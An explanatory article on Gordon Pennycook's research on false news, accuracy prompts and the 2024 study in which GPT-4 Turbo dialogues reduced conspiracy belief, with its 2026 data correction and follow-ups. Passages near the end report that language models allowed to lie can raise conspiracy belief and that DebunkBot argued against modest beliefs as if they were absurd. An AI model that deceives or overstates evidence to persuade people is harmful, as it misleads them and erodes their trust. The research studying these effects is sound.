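# Gordon Pennycook on misinformation, AI persuasion and chatbot dialogues that reduce conspiracy belief

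## Pennycook's earlier research on false news and accuracy prompts

Gordon Pennycook is a cognitive psychologist at Cornell University who studies how people reason and why they believe and share false claims. He earned his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in 2016, held a Banting fellowship (a Canadian postdoctoral award) at Yale, and worked at the University of Regina before moving to Cornell. His profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center informally describes his interest as "the science of human stupidity". As a graduate student, he led a 2015 study of "pseudo-profound bullshit", in which participants rated the profundity of random sentences made of abstract buzzwords. The study won an Ig Nobel Peace Prize, as the University of Waterloo reported in *Psych scholar whose research gained global attention graduates*.

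In 2024 Pennycook, Thomas Costello and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment followed about ten years of research on why people fall for false claims, and Pennycook's answer to that question is still disputed.

### Failing to think, or thinking for one's side

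Many researchers explain belief in false political news by motivated reasoning, which is reasoning biased towards a conclusion that suits one's identity, group or wishes. On this view, Trump supporters believe a fabricated story about Hillary Clinton because they want to believe it. In the legal scholar Dan Kahan's stronger version, careful thought makes things worse, because people who are good at it use it to defend their side and end up more polarised. Pennycook and Rand hold the older and simpler view that thinking generally helps, and that people believe false news mostly because they think too little.

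The two views lead to opposite predictions about cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer by thinking it through. Psychologists measure it with short trick problems. One of them asks for the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when the two together cost $1.10. The intuitive answer is ten cents, which 65% of the participants in one of Pennycook's samples gave. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. If Kahan is right, people who score well on such problems should be more likely than others to believe false headlines that flatter their own party. If people believe false news because they don't think enough, high scorers should believe it less, whichever party it flatters.

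Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased* (2019), tested this with 3,446 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first of two studies, 802 people rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. A third of each set favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and the rest had no political content. The second study used 24 political headlines and a larger sample.

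Kahan's predicted correlation did not appear. Among people who preferred Clinton to Trump, reflection scores correlated negatively with belief in false pro-Democratic headlines, at −.25 in the first study and −.20 in the second. Among those who preferred Trump, the correlations for false pro-Republican headlines were −.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and −.14. In both groups, people with higher reflection scores were better at telling true headlines from false. Participants in general were better at this when the headlines suited their politics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisanship stops people from using their judgement. When Pennycook and Rand analysed the headlines individually, they found that more reflective people believed implausible headlines less and plausible ones more, regardless of the headlines' political slant.

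The correlations are modest, though. Across all participants and headlines, reflection correlated with the ability to tell true from false at .27 in the first study and .22 in the second, or roughly 5 to 7% of the variation between people. The link held after controlling for age, gender, education and conservatism, but these studies don't establish that reflection causes the difference. A later experiment by Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, came closer to showing cause. Participants led to rely on emotion rated false stories as more accurate than participants led to rely on reason did.

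Defenders of motivated reasoning object to measuring judgement by the gap between a person's ratings of true and false news. If someone rates every politically congenial headline one step higher than every hostile one, whether true or false, the gap stays the same and the measure misses the partisan bias. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, a study that fits rival models of judgement to data, cites two reanalyses in which Rathje and colleagues, and separately Gawronski, argue that *Lazy, not biased* underestimated the influence of partisanship. The survey *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports that follow-up studies also disagree. Ross and colleagues corroborated Pennycook and Rand with 1,973 participants, while Calvillo and Smelter found the opposite.

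Ben Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have replied that the usual experiments cannot show that partisan motives bias how people judge evidence. In a typical design, Democrats and Republicans read the same piece of evidence, and each side finds it more convincing when it favours that side. But the two groups also held different beliefs before they began. Someone with no partisan motive who had read different newspapers for twenty years would also, quite reasonably, distrust a report that contradicted what they already believed. Because experimenters cannot assign party loyalty at random, they cannot tell whether bias or prior belief produced the pattern.

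Paying people for accuracy partly avoids the problem, because payment does not change their prior beliefs. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and Van Bavel (2023) paid American participants for correct answers about political headlines in experiments with 3,364 people. The payments cut partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because participants became more willing to accept true news from the opposing party. So motivation accounts for some of the bias. The other 70% could come from prior beliefs, or from motives too strong for a small payment to change. Paid participants may also have thought harder, which would fit Pennycook's account as well as Rathje's.

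### From belief to sharing

Reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they hardly used this ability when deciding what to share. In the second study of *Lazy, not biased*, they were less willing to share both false and true headlines. The correlation between reflection and sharing discernment (willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones) was between −.02 and .11.

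Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, measured this gap in the first weeks of the pandemic. They showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus, and randomly assigned each participant either to judge the headlines' accuracy or to say whether they would share them. Answers to true and false headlines differed by 0.66 standard deviations among people judging accuracy, but by 0.12 among people deciding what to share. For false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share them than rated them accurate.

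One could conclude that people share falsehoods knowingly, as trolls or loyal partisans. Pennycook and Rand think that for most people the question of accuracy never comes up. Users scroll quickly, news arrives between baby photos and cat videos, and the platform displays how many friends liked each post. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, set this out as a model of limited attention. The value to a person of sharing a post *x* is

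U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) stands for how false or misleading the post is, and each C stands for some other feature, such as humour or political fit. The β terms are preferences. The term β_F is how much the person dislikes spreading falsehoods, and the others are how much they care about the remaining features. The *a* terms are attention. Each is 1 if the person considers that feature when deciding and 0 if not, and a person can consider only some of the features at once. The higher U is, the more likely the person is to share.

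Suppose someone gives avoiding falsehood a weight of 3 and political fit a weight of 2, but can consider only one of them at a time. If they are thinking about politics, a false story that suits their party is worth +2 to them, and they share it. If they are thinking about accuracy, the same story is worth −3, and they don't share it, even though their values are the same. When the group fitted the model to experimental data, the average participant weighted accuracy at least as heavily as political fit, but participants often failed to consider accuracy at all.

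If that is right, a reminder such as the accuracy prompt should be enough. In the most common version, participants first judge whether a single unrelated, non-political headline is accurate, supposedly as a pretest for another study. Then they say which of a series of other headlines they would share. A control group goes through the same procedure without the reminder. The prompt contains no information about the headlines that follow, so no platform or government has to decide what is true.

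The researchers score the outcome as

sharing discernment = (willingness to share true headlines) − (willingness to share false headlines)

so that a person who would share 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Someone who cuts back on everything equally gains nothing by this measure, and that is the reason for using it.

In the second COVID-19 study, with 856 participants, sharing discernment was 2.8 times as high after the prompt as in the control group. This ratio, which press coverage repeated, exaggerates the gain, which was 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Discernment in the control group was so low that it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so almost any gain would have produced a large ratio. The pattern across headlines is better evidence: the less accurate a headline seemed to other people, the more the prompt lowered willingness to share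 it, with a correlation of .76 between perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect. That is what one would expect if participants had begun to ask themselves whether the headlines were true. In other experiments, opening with a question about how funny or entertaining a headline was had no such effect.

In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues tested the prompt on Twitter, where they could measure what people actually shared rather than what they said they would share. As Pennycook and Rand describe the experiment, the team chose users who had shared articles from Breitbart and Infowars, two highly partisan right-wing sites, and followed them from innocuous automated accounts with names like "CookingBot". Users who followed back received a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of one neutral headline. Each user got the message on a randomly chosen date, so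 on any given day the researchers could compare users who had already received it with those who had not. In the 24 hours after the message, users shared links from more trustworthy news sources. Few answered the message, and none knew that they were in a study, so they were unlikely to be trying to please the researchers. The experiment was too small to detect any effect beyond the first day.

### The replication dispute

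The Center for Open Science, which organises large-scale checks of published findings, invited a team at Cambridge to repeat the second COVID-19 study. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, followed the original materials closely but replaced some outdated headlines with new ones supplied by Pennycook's group. The first 701 participants showed no effect. The programme's rules then called for a second round, and across all 1,583 participants the prompt had a small effect, increasing sharing discernment by 0.015, compared with 0.039 in the original study. In the replication, discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it.

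The Cambridge team also found a discrepancy between the original paper and its preregistration. Before collecting data, Pennycook's group had predicted that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. The paper did not mention this prediction and instead reported better discernment, which came from greater willingness to share true headlines. The registered analysis did concern discernment, so the group had not switched tests after seeing the data. The replication fitted the registered prediction better than the original study had, because its participants became less willing to share false headlines while their willingness to share true ones changed little. The effect was statistically significant among Democrats but not among Republicans, though the evidence was too uncertain to establish a difference between the parties.

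*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of every accuracy-prompt experiment their group ran between 2017 and 2020, published or not. It covers 20 experiments with 26,863 participants. Average willingness to share, on the scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

| | True headlines | False headlines | Sharing discernment |
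|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| After an accuracy prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

Discernment rose by 0.040, about 73% of its starting value; the statistical model, which weights the experiments, puts the increase at 71.7%. The effect looks smaller when false and true news are considered separately. Willingness to share false news fell by about a tenth, and willingness to share true news did not reliably change. On that point, the data support the Cambridge team's explanation of how the prompt works.

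The meta-analysis shows that the effect was not a fluke, and because it includes the group's unpublished experiments, selective publication cannot have produced the average. Attentive participants responded more strongly, which counts against Roozenbeek and colleagues' suggestion that inattentive survey-takers drive the effect. But all the data came from one group. The gain was larger on Mechanical Turk than on panels that resemble the American population, where it was 0.030, still twice what the replication found. Results varied a good deal between experiments, which makes both the weak replication and the strong original result less surprising.

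The remaining dispute was whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans. In 2022 a group led by Sander van der Linden wrote to *Psychological Science*, which had published the COVID-19 study, that the prompts had "little to no effect" on them. Pennycook told Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, that most American research on the sharing of misinformation concerns right-wing material, so a prompt that didn't affect Republicans would hardly be worth using. The two sides agreed to an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the analyses in advance.

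Martel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, ran 70 statistical models over 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 models, but in half of them the effect was significantly smaller than among Democrats. The gap between the parties appeared with the single-headline prompt, which one of the two teams regarded as a critical test, but was inconsistent when the researchers changed the measure of partisanship, the rules for excluding participants or the type of prompt. Depending on the model, sharing of falsehoods fell by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, according to Fleischman. The claim that prompts had "little to no effect" on the right was wrong, but it was at least reasonable to suspect a weaker effect there. Pennycook still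 calls the partisan difference "pretty ambiguous".

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, including Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the largest field test. The researchers turned the reminder into advertisements and ran randomised trials with 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial were 2.6% less likely to share any in the hour after seeing the advertisement. This means that about 26 of every 1,000 who would otherwise have shared misinformation did not. The effect is typical of online advertising and cheap to achieve, but much smaller than the "nearly tripled" result of 2020.

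Outside opinion on accuracy prompts has stayed cautious. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, calls their replicability "somewhat mixed" and cites a study that found no effect on American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters. It also notes that nudges seem to become less effective the more often people see them. Pennycook and Rand do not expect the effect of one reminder to last, because attention shifts easily, so a platform would have to keep repeating the prompt, which may weaken it.

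### Repetition, labels, crowds and sanctions

Pennycook has also studied how platforms' practices make falsehoods more or less credible. People rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. In 2018 he, Tyrone Cannon and Rand reported that seeing a fabricated headline just once made it seem more accurate later. Warning labels can also add to the credibility of false stories, because when a platform marks only some of them as disputed, readers may assume that the unmarked ones have been checked. Pennycook, Rand and colleagues found this in experiments published in 2020 and named it the implied truth effect. Professional fact-checkers cannot label everything, but ordinary people might help. Pennycook and Rand report that the average ratings of even small groups of laypeople can agree with fact-checkers as well as fact-checkers agree with one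 another. Laypeople's ratings have also helped researchers examine whether platforms are biased against conservatives. In *Nature* in 2024, Mosleh, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues reported that Twitter had suspended conservative users more often than liberal ones, but that the conservatives had also shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of laypeople decided which sites were low in quality. A platform that applied a neutral rule against misinformation would therefore still suspend more conservatives, so unequal suspension rates alone do not prove bias.

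## The 2024 experiment on AI dialogues and conspiracy belief

Pennycook's research on headlines studied claims that people glance at for a few seconds. Conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful plotters, are a harder test of his view that thinking helps. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and many psychologists had concluded that evidence would not change their minds.

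That conclusion rests on the idea that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, such as the need for certainty, security or a sense of control. Someone who feels powerless may prefer to think that a hidden group runs the world than that nobody does. People whose belief meets such a need have a reason to ignore counterevidence, and motivated reasoning on behalf of their political side adds another. On this account, facts should do very little to change their belief unless their needs or loyalties change first.

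Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed a simpler explanation, that earlier corrections had been too generic. One person may believe that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job because of how a building fell, and another because of something a politician said. A leaflet about the building gives the second person no reason to reconsider. A human debater would need to know the details of every theory, and Rand told Nieman Lab that finding such an expert was impossible in practice. A large language model is trained on information about most of these subjects and can respond to each person's particular argument. An AI dialogue should therefore change believers' minds if they had simply never met good answers to their own evidence, but fail if psychological needs protect the belief.

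### How the experiment worked

The team ran Study 1 in January 2024 and Study 2 in February and March. They recruited Americans from a paid online panel, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, which the researchers call the focal conspiracy, and then explained what had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, summarized the description in one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who named no genuine conspiracy theory, rated their theory below 50 or found the summary inaccurate.

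They then randomly assigned about 60% of participants to discuss their conspiracy theory with the model. The other 40%, the control group, chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. For the first group, the researchers gave the model each participant's theory, reasons and belief score, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was unsupported. The participant's reasons served as the opening message, so the model's first reply addressed their evidence.

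The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the one-sentence summary again. The team recontacted the Study 1 participants after 10 days and after two months.

Rand gave an example of the kind of argument involved in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that To Vima carried. Believers in the inside-job theory often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel beams. The reply accepts this fact but explains that the conclusion does not follow, because a steel structure can fail without melting. Steel loses about half its strength at the temperatures of the fires in the towers, which burned for over an hour in one tower and nearly two in the other.

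In Study 2, the researchers addressed some weaknesses of Study 1. Participants in Study 1 had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which may have made them more willing to endorse one. In that study, 72.2% did. For Study 2, the researchers dropped the list and asked more neutrally whether participants found any conspiracy theory compelling, and the share fell to 64.6%. They also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to have a chatbot write their answers.

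### Results as first published

The figures in this part are those of September 2024, before the authors corrected their data. The main analysis compares the two groups while allowing for where each person started:

belief after = a + b × (AI dialogue) + c × (belief before)

The AI dialogue term is 1 for people who discussed their theory and 0 for the control group, so b is the dialogue's effect in points on the belief scale.

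| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall in belief compared with control (b, sign reversed) | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Average fall after the AI dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Average fall in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The widely quoted figure of "about 20%" is the average fall in belief as a share of the starting score. A person who begins at 80 and drops by 20% ends at 64, which is still on the believing side of the scale. In Study 1, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of 50, against 2.4% of the control group. Most participants still leaned towards belief, so To Vima's summary that most of them changed their minds overstates the result. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) is more accurate in saying that about one in four abandoned the theory.

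The effect did not fade measurably. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, average belief among those who answered changed by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of just over two points either way. About a third of participants had dropped out by then, though they had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed. The paper also includes a pessimistic calculation, which assumes that people who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points. However, that calculation treats only 14% of the sample as missing, which is close to the dropout rate at 10 days and well below the rate at two months.

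The dialogues significantly reduced belief in 11 of the 12 common types of theory that participants brought. Belief fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points more for theories about COVID-19, both of which are tied to strong political loyalties.

The dialogues changed some people's beliefs much less than average. The effect was 5.8 points among those who rated the theory as most important to their worldview, and the confidence interval almost reached zero. It was 9.1 points among the tenth of participants most inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general. People with little trust in AI or in institutions also changed less.

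Belief in theories that the conversation did not cover also fell. Across the 15 well-known theories in Study 1, excluding any that matched the participant's own, average belief fell by 3.1 points after the AI dialogue and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Many participants had never believed most of those theories, so the average had little room to fall. For the theories they did believe, belief fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group, and a difference of 5.3 points remained after two months. The control group's 3.3-point fall is probably a statistical artefact, since people who give a high rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time.

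In Study 2 the researchers asked participants what they intended to do. Those who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. The slight drop in their willingness to join a protest supporting the theory was not statistically significant, but few had wanted to protest in the first place.

The team also checked whether the AI had persuaded people with falsehoods. A professional fact-checker assessed all 128 claims in example conversations from 11 groups of theories and rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. This suggests that the AI was accurate in typical conversations, but 128 claims are a small sample from thousands of long exchanges.

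### The 2026 correction

By mid-June 2026 *Science* had attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper, a warning to readers that the journal is looking into a possible problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The authors' code had not applied the screening rules as the manuscript described, so the analysis did not include exactly the people it should have. An error in merging code had also added extra rows to the public data file. As a result, other researchers would have struggled to reproduce some of the published values.

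The sample counts in the accepted manuscript are inconsistent. The abstract gives 2,190 participants, but the methods section gives 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327. Within Study 1, subtracting the listed exclusions from the 1,190 people who began the survey leaves 753, not 774.

The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data. They reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello declined to discuss details during the journal's review but told Retraction Watch that no finding or conclusion would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). This was the authors' own judgement, which the journal was still evaluating.

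On 29 September 2026 the authors released corrected files in the data archive Dryad, under the title *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After correct screening, Study 1 has 748 participants and Study 2 has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The paper had described "robust" standard errors, which allow for uneven scatter in the data, but the original code calculated ordinary ones. The correction keeps the ordinary ones. The choice between the two affects the margins of error but not the estimated effects.

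The list of corrections and the revised results for each analysis are in a package in another archive, Zenodo. The 16.8 and 12.3 points given above are the original estimates. The corrected ones may differ somewhat, but are unlikely to differ enough to matter. Study 2 shrank by 207 people, or 13%. If the correction only removed those people, their average effect would have had to be about 92 points on a 100-point scale to account for the whole 12.3. The September release doesn't indicate whether *Science* has accepted the correction or lifted its expression of concern, so the paper's formal standing is uncertain.

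Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Errors in the original data file cannot explain his results, so they matter more here than the authors' assurances. Nyhan also thought the episode showed why journals should rerun authors' code on their data before publishing a paper.

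### Reception and criticism

Costello told Bittel, in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, that the effect was four to five times what the team had expected and that they had rechecked all the data. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Bago and Bonnefon (2024) compared the effect with earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief by encouraging analytical thinking, which had produced drops of one to six points. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation, was most struck by how long the change lasted, according to George Washington University's *AI chatbot shows promise in talking people out of conspiracy theories* (2024). In February 2026, a few months before the expression of concern, the paper received the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the publisher of *Science*,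 gives to its outstanding paper of the year.

Pennycook concluded that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided that it addresses what people actually believe. Daniel Toribio-Florez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, disagreed with part of that reading in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024). He welcomed the experiment but noted that the effect was no more than about 10% among the most committed believers. Someone who goes from 95 to 85 has some doubt but still believes the theory. He also thought it too early to give up on the needs account, because meeting people's needs might still help to prevent or reduce conspiracy beliefs.

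His figure fits most of the subgroup results, although one of the study's analyses put the typical fall at about 15 points for people with very high general conspiracy belief. His second point is sound, because the experiment tested whether evidence can weaken an existing belief, and a need for control could still explain why people adopted the belief in the first place. Costello and his co-authors accept that needs and motives may play some part. Their result does rule out the strong version of the theory, in which believers are more or less immune to facts.

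Other objections concern the design. The participants were Americans who take surveys for money and were willing to write about their beliefs. The researchers repeated the experiment with people from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents are less attentive and mostly do commercial surveys, and found that belief fell by 11.0 points. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on unusually diligent participants, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not hold in other countries or among people active in conspiracy groups. John Kerr of the University of Otago noted in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* that some people drift in and out of conspiracy beliefs. A survey that admits anyone with a score of 50 or more will include many of them.

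All the outcomes were also self-reports. Participants could see what the AI was trying to do, and some may have lowered their scores to be agreeable. The best evidence against this explanation is that the change was still there two months later and had spread to theories the AI had not argued against. There is also some evidence from the 1.2% of participants who named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, whereas people who were merely being polite should have lowered their scores there too. But this group had only about 26 people, and the estimate for them was extremely imprecise.

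A measure of actual behaviour would have been more convincing. In part of Study 2, the researchers tried one by inviting participants to sign a petition, written by GPT-4 Turbo, against their own conspiracy theory. The model often wrote petitions that didn't clearly oppose the theory. For someone who believed that the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition for more government openness about aliens. Other people rated the petitions and found that only 49% clearly opposed the theory in question, and the researchers dropped the measure.

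Another problem is that participants in the control group spent eight minutes talking about cats and dogs and did not think about their conspiracy theory at all. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI's evidence from the effect of explaining a belief to a polite listener. The group's later experiments addressed this. *Just the facts* reports that the effect vanished when the AI offered no counterevidence, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* compares dialogues with a written fact sheet.

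Kerr's larger worry was that the same technique might persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) later tested this.

The most practical objection is that committed believers will not open a chat designed to change their minds. Costello and his co-authors concede it is "quite unlikely" that many will. They suggest showing AI-written information to people who search for conspiracy terms, or having AI accounts reply to conspiracy posts on social media. Bago and Bonnefon doubt that either would work as well as the experiment, because a short search summary loses the length and personal detail that made the dialogues effective, and users may find the AI accounts intrusive and block them. They think friends and relatives might do better, by persuading a believer to try the conversation or by using the AI's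 arguments and calm tone themselves.

### DebunkBot

The team built a free public version of the tool, DebunkBot, in time for the press coverage in September 2024. As in the experiment, the visitor describes a theory, rates it, argues with the AI and rates it again. The version Bittel describes runs on Google's Gemini instead of GPT-4. Teachers have told Costello that they use DebunkBot in lessons on critical thinking.

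Costello gave the researcher Justin Dollman access to the site's data, and Dollman analysed its first months. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) reports that more than 30,000 people had visited by January 2025, but that the great majority left without finishing the conversation. Among those in the analysis, 61% were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% were as certain as before and 17% were more certain. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to begin and end with a certainty of 100.

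These figures are a poor measure of the effect's size, because the site has no control group and about a third of visitors withheld their data. Some visitors were clearly testing the bot, since 6% began and ended at 0. The visitors were also not the people the tool is meant to reach. About 68% were Democrats or leaned that way, 11.5% leaned Republican, and more had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma. The first wave of visitors probably found the site through news coverage of the study, which may explain the mix.

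Dollman also tried the bot and found a weakness in its instructions, which were to lower the user's belief however modest or plausible it was. In a branch of the site for people who disagree with experts, he suggested that low-carbohydrate diets might have health benefits beyond cutting calories, and gave the idea a 55% chance of being true. The AI argued as though he were certain of something absurd. Dollman suggested that a better tool would aim for the level of confidence the evidence supports, which might sometimes mean moving a person only slightly.

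More recently, the group has brought the tool to social media, where people already argue. Rand told the *Wall Street Journal* that there were versions on Bluesky and that versions for X and Facebook were on the way. On Bluesky, a user can tag the bot under a post to have it assess the claim publicly. The person who wrote the post may ignore the reply, but others reading the comments can see it.

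## Why the dialogues change minds, and for which beliefs

The 2024 experiment did not establish which part of the dialogue changed people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand credit the evidence, but the AI also tailored its replies to each person and stayed polite, and participants may have seen it as more neutral than a human opponent. If the evidence persuades people, a well-informed person could achieve the same result, but if people defer to machines, the effect depends on their continuing to trust AI.

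### Taking the dialogue apart

In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers changed these features one at a time. In the paper's first study, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory each discussed it with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the dialogue.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI was to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
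| Concise | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Open about its aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Participants were told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Shorter statement | The statement they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | They rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI was to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

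Only the no-facts version differed reliably from the standard one. It reduced belief by 3.8 points, about two-thirds less than the standard version did. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, called the no-facts version's effect null, but in the November 2026 version of the paper the effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Study 1 had no control group, so a small part of the fall may have happened without any argument. In Study 2, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated.

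The transcripts are good evidence that rapport is not the main cause. In the no-facts version, where the model could not use evidence, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages it asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. Another language model rated the rapport in each conversation. The no-facts version had as much rapport as the standard one but changed few minds. The inform-only version had much less rapport and worked as well as the standard one.

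The no-facts instruction removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical rebuttals, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a fact from that of a good argument. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so warmth or length might add two or three points without being detected. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models allowed to lie could also raise belief, so the "facts" do not have to be true to persuade.

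Study 1 did not test tailoring, because the AI knew each participant's own reasons in every version. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, provides indirect evidence that tailoring helps. In that study, 112 participants discussed the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. 60% of the claims they made in support of the theory were unique to one participant, so a leaflet that answered the common arguments would have missed most of them.

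### Whether the speaker matters

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Everyone was talking to GPT-4o. After two rounds, belief in conspiracy theories had fallen by about 10 points, and neither the label nor a more human writing style made a significant difference. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

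In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, the Dutch and German team of Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot introduced either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist. Confidence in the theory fell much more with the human label (about 13 points) than with the AI label (7 points), although the team had expected the AI label to work better. It barely changed in the control group. The gap between the labels may be somewhat inflated, because the team excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and made no equivalent exclusion in the AI condition. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health matters, and that public attitudes to chatbots had soured since Boissin's study.

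The two studies' findings differ on whether the label matters, but neither supports the idea that the dialogues work because people defer to a neutral machine. Trust still plays some part. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, *Just the facts* reports that the effect grew by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, though people with fairly low trust still changed by 10.7 points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had been led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive. In Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin cautioned that the label's lack of effect in her experiment doesn't mean it never matters.

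### Other beliefs

Pennycook predicted in 2024 that "any type of belief" not based on good evidence "could be shifted" (*AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes*, Los Angeles Times). He and his colleagues have since tested this on several kinds of belief.

Conspiracy theories about breaking news should be difficult for an AI that relies on evidence to counter, because little evidence is available yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes experiments in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The Trump experiment had 789 participants, and its main analysis covers the 472 who held a conspiratorial view. According to an earlier abstract, some Democrats believed that the shooting had been staged, while some Republicans suspected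 that insiders had arranged it. Participants argued with Google's Gemini, chatted with it about cats and dogs, or read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about the event.

The table shows how much further belief fell with an AI dialogue than without one in these experiments and in the antisemitism study. In the antisemitism study, the alternative to the dialogue was a short statement calling the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory.

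| Conspiracy theories about | Believers analysed | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with a short text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt on Trump | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (fact sheet) |
| Kirk's assassination | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (fact sheet) |
| Jews | 1,224 | 13.1 points | 9.3 points (statement) |

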